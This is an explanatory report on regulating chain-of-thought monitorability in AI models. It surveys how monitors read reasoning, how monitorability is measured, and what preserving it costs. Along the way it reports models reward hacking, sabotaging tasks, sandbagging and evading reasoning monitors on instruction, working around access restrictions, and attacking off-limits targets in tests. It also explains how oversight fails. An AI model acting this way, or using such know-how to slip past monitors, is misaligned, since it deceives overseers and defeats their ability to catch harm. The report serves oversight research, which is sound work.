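# Should regulators require developers to train AI models for internal monitorability?

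## What it means to monitor a model's reasoning and internals

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect or predict an AI model's misbehavior from what it can observe of the model. The monitor may be a person but is usually a program, often another AI model. Monitorability matters to regulators because the leading models of 2026 write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, and developers who read that text sometimes find a plan to cheat or deceive. Some cheaper or more capable designs would leave less of the reasoning in writing. The question for regulators is whether the law should make developers give up some performance so that other people can see how their models reason.

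The question became public in September 2026. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) described a report that OpenAI had built its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, a technique that passes data through the same layers several times before the model writes its next word. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny using the technique but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that both men had signed the same position paper fourteen months earlier. That paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), called readable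 reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" and asked developers to measure it, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train or deploy.

Days after the dispute began, Pachocki (2026) conceded in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on written reasoning, and called for widely mandated safety bars for continued development. In November, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) made the legal case in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability.

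### Why long reasoning passes through text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which represent each token of the text so far as a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result, and the final layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the stack again. Researchers call each run through the stack a forward pass.

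During a pass, information moves only up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the upper layers at one token can reach the lower layers at a later token only if the model writes it out, because the written token goes back in at the bottom. If a problem takes 500 steps, each depending on the one before, and the stack has room for 100, no single pass can solve it, however many calculations the model does in parallel. But a model that writes down its progress can continue from there in the next pass. This written work is the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Korbak and colleagues describe it as the model's working memory for hard tasks.

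*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) made this argument quantitative. It treats a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and defines the circuit's depth as the number of operations along its longest path. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of that computation without an interpretable step. Because a different circuit might compute the same thing in fewer operations, the formal definition uses the shallowest circuit of manageable size. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so the published figures are upper bounds.

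For a standard transformer with L layers, T tokens of text and lists of D numbers, the depth grows in proportion to L × (log T + log D). Because it grows only with the logarithm of T, a longer document gives the model hardly any more room for serial reasoning that it does not write down. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound is 11,662 operations at the maximum text length, and the length of the text accounts for only 340 of them. A recurrent network, which passes unread numbers from each token to the next, has a depth that grows with (L + T) × log D, so every further token adds room. If a model can store its results in a lasting memory that nobody can read, the depth has no bound. Recurrent depth, the technique in the Astra reports, is a milder change by this measure. Running the layers three times per token roughly triples the depth, but the model must still write a token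 before it goes on.

On a hard enough task, some of the information that a model uses must be in its written reasoning, but people may not be able to understand it, and the incriminating part may not be there. Korbak and colleagues give pretraining as the reason people might understand the text. In this long first stage, a model learns to predict mostly human writing and picks up a strong tendency to use words as people do. On easier tasks the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, so a monitor depends on the model's tendency to do so anyway. It is an open question whether the gravest harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that many do, especially those that involve planning and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control, but they expect exceptions.

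A second reason to read the text comes from how developers train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. If developers reward or penalize only the result, the model has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a private space where a person can think without punishment. Models have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their chains of thought before exploiting flaws in their tests or sabotaging a task.

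### Actions, chains of thought and internals

A monitor can read a model's actions, its chain of thought or its internals, meaning the numerical activity and weights inside it.

A model's actions include its final answer, the commands it ran and the files it changed. They are the most direct evidence of harm, and they remain available however the model is redesigned. But they are poor evidence of intent, because a careful saboteur's code may look like an honest mistake. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, across 13 evaluations and 24 test environments, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. The monitor need not be as capable as the model it monitors. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, to check a stronger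 one, o3-mini, for reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by exploiting flaws in how it is graded.

The chain of thought doesn't show reasoning that the model never wrote down, so a clean transcript is weak evidence of safety on any task the model could have done without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's results also varied by test, and monitorability was very low on one that checked whether the model's reasoning revealed that it was flattering the user. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) explains why a monitor needs to check both reasoning and actions. A model that could reason unseen could plan subtler actions, and a model whose actions nobody checked could do something blatant that needs no planning.

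A model's internals contain everything it computes, including what it leaves out of the text, but in the form of numbers. Researchers have to train tools to translate these numbers and then check whether the translation is right. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026), an issue brief from the leading developers' industry body, judged that such methods might one day replace chain-of-thought monitoring but did not yet offer similar insight. Pachocki hopes to combine the two approaches by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals.

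Outsiders see much less than developers do. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, OpenAI gives its customers only summaries of the reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console but sends only a cryptographic signature to customers' programs. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has hidden the chain of thought since its first reasoning product, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily to stop competitors from training on it. Only those who hold a model's weights can examine its internals. A requirement that others can see a model's reasoning or internals might therefore mean access for the public, a regulator, an outside auditor or a separate team within the company, and these are very different demands.

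### Monitorability, faithfulness and interpretability

OpenAI calls monitorability a two-sided property because it depends on both the monitor and the model. A monitorability score can therefore rise because someone built a better monitor, even if the model hasn't changed.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Interpretability here means the ability to explain what a model did by the mechanisms inside it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which open models were given factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority, and some answers changed. A monitor could tell the changed answers from the unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the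 change, so the behavior was monitorable without being interpretable. Faithfulness is also separate from monitorability, because a chain of thought could mention the authority and give the monitor all it needed while leaving out half of what influenced the answer.

Monitorability has no settled definition, so a legislator would have to choose one. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines it as how faithfully and informatively a model's reasoning text reflects its internal computation. A law based on this definition would require faithfulness as well as detection, and an inspector would find compliance harder to test.

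### How monitorability can be lost

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning, mostly without intending to. Later work supports some of these worries better than others.

More reinforcement learning is the least certain threat to monitorability. Pretraining on human text ties a model to human language, but rewarding correct results does not, so with enough reinforcement learning the reasoning might drift away from legible English. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak noted that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, but that it is unclear how much this hampers monitors. In December 2025 OpenAI reported no material loss of monitorability over two of its largest training runs, and a gain in the early steps. Xiong and colleagues found that such early gains depend heavily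 on the training data and do not follow from better reasoning performance. More recently, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, a model's ability to shape its own chain of thought on instruction. Models' greater control over fluent reasoning may turn out to be a bigger problem than drift into gibberish.

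The clearest evidence that training can make reasoning harder to monitor comes from direct pressure on the reasoning text. Developers apply this pressure when they reward reasoning that is short, follows a certain style or contains nothing offensive. In the extreme case, they penalize the model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. Baker and colleagues studied this during training, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) summarizes their finding that pressure against a monitor produces reasoning that evades it. The transcript then looks better but is less useful to the developer. Korbak and colleagues do not reject all supervision of reasoning, because some forms might improve safety by more than the lost visibility reduces it.

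Indirect pressure can do similar damage even when nobody grades the reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning. If the people who rate a model's answers can see its chain of thought, their preferences about it may influence later training. A developer who uses a monitor only to find and fix flawed training tasks still selects, over many training runs, for models that the monitor does not catch. Pachocki describes a newer form of the problem. Models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate out the reasoning they meant to leave unsupervised.

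New architectures would remove the bottleneck by letting a model do its multi-step reasoning in its internals instead of writing it as text, which is called latent reasoning or neuralese. The model would then not need to put any of its thoughts into words, however its developer trained it. Researchers do not yet know how much this would reduce monitorability. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) treats as an open question whether monitors could recover from latent reasoning what they now get from text.

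Evidence from 2026 suggests that monitoring could also weaken because models are getting better at reasoning without the scratchpad, a possibility Korbak and colleagues mention only among their limitations. OpenAI found in November that models with lower perplexity after pretraining (those that predict text better) could do more reasoning with no chain of thought. Together with the findings on controllability, this led its researchers to expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered further evidence of the same link and urged every leading developer to publish its own figures. The link is awkward for regulators, who could forbid an architecture but could not forbid better pretraining without capping capability itself.

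### Two aims and three kinds of rule

Proposals to protect monitorability often conflate two aims that require different things of developers. The first is to stop developers from training models in ways that make them illegible. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's norms serve this aim: all else equal, developers should not train chains of thought to "look nice", and should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks. The second is to have developers train or build models to be more legible than they would otherwise be. The work on direct pressure shows why conflating the two is dangerous. A developer required to produce legible reasoning could reward reasoning that reads well, which the first aim rules out.

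Training models to reason legibly still shows some promise, however. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report a method that uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to evade. It adds a stage at the end of training that rewards a chain of thought for being statistically informative about the model's own output. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on synthetic documents. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. However, text that predicts an output may not reveal the motive for it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* focuses on model design instead, seeking models that put more of their reasoning into text while remaining competitive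 with latent designs.

Regulators could pursue either aim through three kinds of rule. A disclosure rule requires a developer to report a property of its model but does not set a level the model must meet. A design rule forbids or requires a given architecture or training practice. A performance standard requires a model to reach a set score but lets the developer choose how.

If a government adopted Redwood Research's proposal, it would be a disclosure rule. Developers could still build what they liked, but they would regularly report, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, including those of unreleased prototypes. A ban on architectures above a certain opaque serial depth would be a design rule. This kind of rule suits the aim of not making models illegible, because an inspector can check for a practice without judging the reasoning that results.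 A requirement that a given monitor catch, say, 95% of planted misbehavior would be a performance standard. Developers could meet it with methods such as Bakker and Anwar's, but they could also train models specifically to pass the test.

Even some disclosure rules can do harm. Requiring developers to publish the chains of thought themselves would give them at least legal and reputational reasons to clean up the text. Because of this risk, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing reasoning to users, and the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publication.

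## How monitorability is measured

All three kinds of rule depend on measurement. A developer can disclose only what it knows how to measure, a performance standard needs a score, and a ban on a type of architecture needs a test for whether an architecture is of that type. Researchers have measured whether a monitor catches a model misbehaving, what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, how readable and truthful its written reasoning is, and how much unwritten reasoning its design allows. A model can improve on some of these measures while getting worse on others.

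### Tests with known answers

The most direct method is to give a model a task, establish independently what it did, and check whether a monitor can work this out. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) introduced OpenAI's suite of such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report that accompanied the model, describes the suite's three types of test and applies them to Astra.

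In an intervention test, the tester changes something in the model's environment, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer. A process test uses a problem with few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a property of the model's output that the tester can check, such as whether its code cheats. In any of these tests, the tester can show the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions, or everything.

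OpenAI summarizes the results with a score called g-mean², which is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (the true positive rate) multiplied by the share of good runs that it doesn't flag (the true negative rate).

Suppose a model attempts 100 coding tasks, cheats on 20 and works honestly on 80. A monitor reads its chains of thought and flags 16 of the cheating runs and 8 of the honest ones. The true positive rate is 16/20, or 0.8, the true negative rate is 72/80, or 0.9, and their product, g-mean², is 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right about 80 of the 100 runs but would score zero, and one that flagged half the runs at random would score about 0.25.

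If the next model cheats on only 10 tasks but its reasoning shows fewer signs of cheating, the monitor might catch 5 of the 10 and still clear 90% of the honest runs. The g-mean² would then fall to 0.45. The new model would cheat half as often, but the monitor would miss 5 cheating runs instead of 4. A regulator would need both the monitorability score and the rate of misbehavior to know how much misbehavior goes undetected.

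The score also doesn't account for how rare misbehavior is in practice. When OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitor flagged 34 of them for serious misalignment. If 34 tasks really did involve serious misalignment, the monitor in the first example would catch about 27 of them and raise about 5,400 false alarms. A monitor with a respectable test score of 0.72 might therefore be useless in a monitoring system, because nearly all of its alarms would be false.

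The score is harder to estimate when a model behaves well, because the tester has fewer bad runs to work with. OpenAI does not report an outcome-property result with fewer than three positive cases, or an intervention result where the change had a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of instances. In one comparison on a test of whether models get the user's consent, two cases that had confused the monitor accounted for most of the difference between Astra and its predecessor. Even an ideal monitor might not score 1 because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, a text can be fully understandable and still lack the information needed to answer a given question.

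Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally rises with the length of the chain of thought, so a developer can increase it somewhat by using more computing power. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, monitorability again rose with length, and monitors that read the reasoning again did better than monitors that saw only actions.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Averaged across the tests, a monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths, as did a monitor given everything. A monitor given only the actions did better on Astra.

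Most of the loss came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more often empty or nearly so, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three tests, including one of sabotage and one of impossible coding tasks, but persisted on two others. In one of those, which used health questions, the added information changed Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent justification.

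The size of the decline depends on how the models are compared. At the medium reasoning setting, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test, largely because it writes much less at that setting. Comparing the models at the same setting is closer to what a customer gets, but comparing them at the same length is a better test of whether the text itself has become less informative. A rule that did not specify the comparison would let the developer choose the more flattering one.

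Only part of the gain from actions alone is real. On two tests, Astra truly improved, acknowledging more often in its final answers that a hint had influenced them. On the sabotage test, it scored better because it was worse at hiding its violations. On some other tests, the monitor had misjudged Sol. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which might also be better at following its own style of reasoning than its successor's.

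OpenAI ran these tests without asking the model to hide anything. It also ran adversarial tests, in which it told Astra to misbehave and, in some conditions, to avoid detection. Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning considerably more often than Sol did. In one test, the monitor caught 100% of Astra's attacks, but it caught fewer when OpenAI merely told Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning. In another, OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge without being caught. The monitor detected less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly 100% of Sol's.

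Monitors that also saw actions caught almost all the sabotage but helped little with deliberate underperformance, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Neither model could do long hidden reasoning undetected. When OpenAI gave them secret mathematics problems that needed at least 1,000 tokens of reasoning, Astra solved some, but a monitor with full access detected it every time. For now, the danger seems largely limited to misbehavior that a model can carry out without writing out its reasoning.

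Over the same period, Astra's alignment scores improved. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 64% of runs on one test, and Astra in 19%. On a set of very hard hacking exercises, Sol attacked a planted, off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34. OpenAI cited these results as its reason for being confident in releasing a less monitorable model.

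That confidence depends partly on monitorability, which declined. OpenAI identified misalignment in the staff simulation by judging the models' chains of thought, so flags may have fallen partly because the reasoning reveals less. The hacking exercises avoid this problem because the tester can check what the model attacked. But in 9.6% of the simulated staff tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such awareness in about half of its samples at the highest effort and concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated security exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, although it may have recognized that the targets were not real.

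### Controllability

A model that can control its chain of thought when instructed to might also be able to control what a monitor sees. The CoT-Control suite tests the ability to follow such instructions with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary benchmark problem with an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told they were being monitored.

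That reassurance does not hold for Astra. When its chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI reports the result by length because longer chains are harder to control. In the AI Security Institute's own test, the figures were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Both tests show a large increase, but Astra would meet a legal limit of, for example, 70% on OpenAI's test and exceed it on the institute's.

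OpenAI has not found the cause of the difference. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that changes in architecture are not the explanation. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning. This rise accompanied a greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes controllability as a likely prerequisite for a model to actively undermine its chain of thought. High controllability is therefore a warning sign, although a model may never use this capability against a monitor. Low controllability is somewhat more informative because it suggests that the model could not disguise its reasoning even if it tried, at least on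 tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

### What a model can do without writing

A more basic measure is how much a model can do without a chain of thought. Researchers express this as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. On competition mathematics, the AI Security Institute estimated this horizon at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

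A second outside estimate used a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports testing Astra on 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, an earlier paper by the same team, including mathematics, puzzles, coding and planning. The team judged Astra's horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes. In *Think Fast*, the team's median forecast was that models might exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

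The range is wide because the test suite has too few hard questions left. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, which leaves the fitted curve almost flat. On the 31 benchmarks that call for a short answer, the raw calculation gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. To get a more plausible figure, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. They defend the assumption by pointing out that Astra already does badly on some short tasks, such as sudoku, but they acknowledge that it is not very principled. The required success rate matters just as much. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time, the same calculation gives about a minute and a half.

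The change since GPT-5.5 in how well models perform without written reasoning is clearer than their absolute level of performance. Without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 28% to 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract pattern-finding. These are large gains on identical questions, and they don't depend on hypothetical benchmarks. The researchers ran the tests through ordinary outside access, with no reasoning tokens recorded, so a regulator could run a similar test without much help from the developer.

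The horizon does not measure whether a model would use this ability to misbehave. The ability to do half an hour of competition mathematics may also be a poor guide to the ability to spend half an hour planning a deception. But a monitor that relies on the chain of thought will probably find nothing on tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the range of such tasks has grown quickly.

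### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on how much serial computation a model can do between one readable step and the next. An analyst can calculate it from the model's design alone, whereas tests of ability show what a trained model has done so far.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate depth by starting at an output, following every path backward until it reaches something a person can read, and adding up the operations along the way. Each operation may combine only two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add both pairs at the same time and one to add the two results. In their worked example, a tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply a simple function. The second takes four, because it must also add four numbers, and the output takes three,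 which gives a total depth of nine.

Calculating the measure by hand takes several hours for a full-size model. The team's automatic calculator takes seconds, but its figures for the Gemma 3 models are about 28% too high because it misses some shortcuts. A larger model does not necessarily score worse. The calculator gave 4,096 for a design with 91 billion parameters that uses only a fraction of them for each token, and 11,268 for a Gemma model with 12 billion.

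The hard part of measuring monitorability is deciding what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and refines it over many rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculated that its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. A developer allowed to decide whether the drafts are readable could honestly report either number.

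*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a Redwood Research paper, proposes a way to decide before training whether a step in a model's reasoning counts as readable. A step counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code. The developer must not have added outputs with no such origin, or retrained the model to treat its words as a code for some other kind of data. Reinforcement learning does not change the classification, even if it turns the text into gibberish. This is deliberate, because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be.

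For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens, with the logarithms rounded up. For a model with 60 layers, lists of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are 12 and 17, so the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. A looped transformer that runs the same 60 layers three times per token has a depth of 14,760. Running them twice gives 9,840, the same as an ordinary transformer with 120 layers, so looping is not a problem in itself. If the model instead passes unread numbers forward in place of words, the depth after 1,000 such steps would be 4.92 million.

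No open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and open models have deepened only slowly in recent years. Developers have instead given models more serial reasoning by letting them write more. The gap on this measure between current designs and full latent reasoning is therefore wide, so a legal boundary between them would be fairly easy to draw.

Low depth guarantees that a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, whatever the model's intentions. High depth shows only that the reasoning could stay hidden. A regulator could limit depth without having to prove that any model had concealed anything, which would be hard to do for reasoning that leaves no trace. However, the limit would restrict only the number of steps, not how much a model achieves with them. Pachocki stated that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which Sheffield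 and colleagues think is compatible with a doubling or tripling since OpenAI's previous models. The time horizon without written reasoning rose more than eightfold between Sol and Astra. The horizon is measured in minutes and depth in operations, so the two increases aren't directly comparable, but models are probably also learning to do more with the depth they have.

### Legibility and faithfulness

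Other measures examine the text itself. Davies and Bearman recommend scoring legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using an AI grader that researchers have calibrated against human ratings. The AI Security Institute judged Astra's raw reasoning to be more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases, but could generally understand it.

A legibility score is easy to produce and would give early warning if a model's reasoning drifted away from English, but it isn't evidence that the text contains the reasoning. In one controllability test, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and answered correctly. A grader would give that text full marks for legibility because it was in clear English.

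Faithfulness tests are meant to catch this sort of gap. Reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways, and Davies and Bearman match a different test to each. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. To detect this, testers add a cue that demonstrably changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. A model may also need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words mean little. To test for this, testers alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance drops as it should. Finally, a model may carry information in its exact choice of words. Testers can detect this by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse.

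Astra's runs on the *Think Fast* suite show that the second possibility is realistic. Its accuracy without written reasoning rose by about 12 percentage points when researchers added 500 counting numbers to each competition mathematics problem. The numbers contained no information about the problem, so Astra must have used the extra positions for its own computation.

Davies and Bearman want developers to report results from a suite of tests run before and after the later stages of training, because a single faithfulness score would hide which kind of failure had occurred. No leading developer does this yet, but outsiders can do some testing themselves. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 frontier models from different developers on how well the models' self-explanations helped predict their behavior.

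### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

Other leading developers have also described their newest models as harder to monitor, but their descriptions do not allow a ranking. Most of the entries below for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from Davies and Bearman's audit of the developers' disclosures up to October 2026.

| Measure | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (2026 Claude models) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 4 Argon) |
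|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with a monitor | Worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when the monitor reads the reasoning, better from actions alone | Tests of covert sabotage, with and without access to the reasoning | Tests with access to actions, reasoning or both; monitoring "more challenging compared to past models" |
| Controllability | 60.9%, up from 16.1%, at 750 to 1,250 tokens | Slightly higher for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos Preview, with the best prompt | No higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length |
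| Legibility | Reported, on its own definition | Reported, on its own definition | Reported on a scale like the one Davies and Bearman recommend |
| Faithfulness | Lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in some settings | A score for unfaithful thinking, present throughout but improving | No systematic results in its safety reports |

Google DeepMind also described Argon's reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Argon could still be harder to monitor, because a model's written reasoning can be honest and still include less of what matters. The clearest sign of change at Anthropic came later, when Lindsey (2026) reported in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

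The developers used different baselines and prompts, and OpenAI published more detail than the others, so the controllability row doesn't show that OpenAI has the least monitorable model. However, all three developers, with different tests and different commercial interests, have reported that at least some part of monitoring has become harder.

### Reading the internals

If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will need to find more of it in the models' internals. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because it expects written reasoning to become less informative. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google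 DeepMind's team had already turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems.

Lindsey writes that the prospect of less informative reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, where the explanation often depends on what the model was thinking when it acted. One approach is to translate internal activity into text, but a translation is hard to check when there is no other record of the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues are also cautious about such text. When they calculate depth, they do not count it as readable steps if it comes from a system heavily trained to compress a model's internal activity into words.

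OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its chain of thought. Before a regulator could rely on either company's tools, an inspector would need to know how often statements such as "this model was planning to disable its monitor" are wrong.

### Which measures could go into a rule

After Astra's release, Micah Carroll of OpenAI called for developers to agree on shared bounds for monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI promised not to accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations, but the system card does not give the limit as a number. The measures a regulator could use to set a numerical limit differ a good deal in how ready they are.

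Opaque serial depth is the measure closest to ready for use in a rule. A developer can calculate it before spending anything on training, and an inspector who has the model's design should get nearly the same answer. The rule would have to define what counts as readable, and specify the longest text and the largest number of loops that the developer allows in use. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way, which removes most of the disagreement over shortcuts in the calculation. Someone would also need the power to revise the formula, because it already gives one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a high figure that the formula's designers attribute to a flaw in the definition.

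Depth could support a disclosure rule now and a design rule against full latent reasoning. It is a weaker basis for fine distinctions among current models. By Pachocki's account, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, even though Astra's monitorability fell.

Controllability and the horizon without written reasoning are good measures to disclose because they moved sharply when monitorability fell and outsiders can test for them. They are not yet suitable for a legal limit because the two controllability figures for Astra differ by 32 percentage points and the plausible range for its horizon runs from 8 minutes to an hour. A regulator could narrow the gap between the controllability figures by prescribing one test and one range of lengths. Measuring the horizon more precisely would require longer tasks, which the tester would have to keep private and replace as models master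 them.

Tests with a monitor come closest to measuring what a regulator cares about, but their scores depend on the monitor, the tasks, the reasoning setting and the number of bad runs. Requiring every model to reach a g-mean² of 0.8 would mean little while each developer chooses all four. It would be more workable to compare each new model with its predecessor, using the same monitor and tasks, and report the results both at the default setting and at equal reasoning lengths. The regulator would still have to decide what the monitor should be allowed to see, since Astra's scores fell with monitors that read its reasoning and rose with monitors that saw only its actions.

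Legibility scores are stable enough to publish, but if regulators made them a target, developers could score well with readable text that didn't contain the model's reasoning. Developers have not agreed on a set of faithfulness tests, and Lindsey treats the evaluation of tools for reading internals as work still to be done. For faithfulness and for these tools, a regulator could at most ask developers to describe what they tested and what they found.

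## What monitorability costs, and why a developer may not pay

The case for a rule depends on what monitorability costs, because developers would have little reason to give it up if it were free. The monitorability tax is the extra cost, or lost capability, of using a more monitorable model instead of the best alternative. As a ratio, it is the compute that a monitorable model needs to reach a given level of capability, divided by the compute that the most compute-efficient model needs to reach the same level. A tax of 1 means that monitorability requires no extra compute, and a tax of 1.5 means that it requires 50% more. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the term more broadly, weighing the developer's overall cost against the benefit to society. The ratio is easier to measure because it leaves out that benefit.

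### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a customer wants a bug fixed. A large model working at low effort writes 10,000 tokens at $20 per million, which costs 20 cents. A smaller model does the job equally well at high effort but writes 60,000 tokens at $5 per million, which costs 30 cents. If the prices reflect the compute used, the tax is 30/20, or 1.5. For a million such tasks a day, a developer would pay an extra $100,000.

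That cost is for inference compute, the compute used to run a finished model. Monitorability can also require more training compute, either because the more monitorable design learns less efficiently or because the developer adds a stage of training, as Bakker and Anwar propose. The developer pays for this once and can spread the cost over every later use. If the cheapest design costs $1 billion to train and the monitorable one costs 20% more, the extra $200 million adds only 2 cents to each of 10 billion tasks.

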